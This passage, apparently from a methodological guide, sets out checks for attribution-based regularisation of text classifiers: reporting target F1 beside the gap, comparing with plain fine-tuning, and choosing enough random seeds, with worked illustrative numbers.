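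A manipulation aimed at one attribution method can also fool a similar one. When Heo and colleagues manipulated the top-ranked pixels using LRP, which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer, they also fooled Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, on 32% to 62% of images by their own criterion. Manipulating Grad-CAM fooled LRP on 2% to 31% of images.

Suppose the handle accounts for 30% of the total Gradient×Input score and 28% of the total occlusion score after plain fine-tuning. The model passes if those shares drop to 2% and 4%, but fails if the Gradient×Input share drops to 2% while the occlusion share is still 26%. The developer should also look at the raw scores, since huge scores that cancel out, like those for income and tax, can make any other share look tiny.

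An independent score can also fail to show a real improvement. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that SHAP scores did not get closer to the rationales even where the classifiers did better on the reversed punctuation. If attribution scores and edited texts disagree, the edited texts are better evidence, because they test the predictions directly.

### Test 4: report target F1 beside the gap

A penalty can pass all three tests and still make the classifier worse at its job. The generalization gap does not reveal this reliably, so a report needs the F1 scores behind it:

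| Invented result | Source F1 | Target F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Pass | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Failure | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The two penalised classifiers have the same gap, but the second classifier's gap shrank only because it got worse on source texts. Harkare and colleagues also report transfer efficiency, the target F1 divided by the source F1, which can likewise improve just because the source F1 falls. It rises from 0.74 to 0.80 for the second classifier.

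### Test 5: compare with plain fine-tuning on the same data

The comparison classifier should start from the same pre-trained model and use the same training texts. Its settings should be chosen with the same effort and with the same target labels, if any were used.

Suppose that a penalised classifier trained on three domains reaches a target F1 of 0.76, and a plain one trained on a single domain reaches 0.70. If plain fine-tuning on all three domains gives 0.71, the penalty passes the check, because it accounts for 0.05 of the 0.06 improvement. If it gives 0.76 instead, the penalty has not improved F1.

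The results with random tokens suggest also comparing against a model trained with an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen tokens. If that model also reaches 0.76, the penalty has some value as general regularisation, but the developer can't attribute the result to the choice of tokens.

### Test 6: use enough seeds

Two runs of the same training can differ by more than the effect of a penalty. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares training with and without rationale-guided attention on 14 tasks. The guidance improved the average score over three runs on 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo, which is about what chance would produce. The paper cautions that confidence intervals from three runs should be interpreted carefully.

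A rough formula gives the number of seeds needed per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, if the standard deviation between seeds is s:

n ≈ 16 × s² / d²

The standard deviation of AGM's gap on tweets was about 0.02. With that much variation, eight seeds are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.028 or more. AGM's average gap differed from those of IRM, DRO and Fish by at most 0.006, and detecting a difference that small would take nearly 180 seeds per method.

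Suppose a penalty raises target F1 by 0.03 on average, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.02 for both methods. With ten seeds per method, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 0.011 to 0.049, so the improvement passes. With three seeds per method, the interval is −0.015 to 0.075, so the same average improvement fails.

Developers also can't train with many seeds and rely on source data to pick the best run. Ferreira and colleagues found no clear correlation between F1 on other domains and either F1 on SST-2 or agreement with rationales. Choosing a run that will do well on tweets therefore requires some labelled tweets, separate from those used for the final score.
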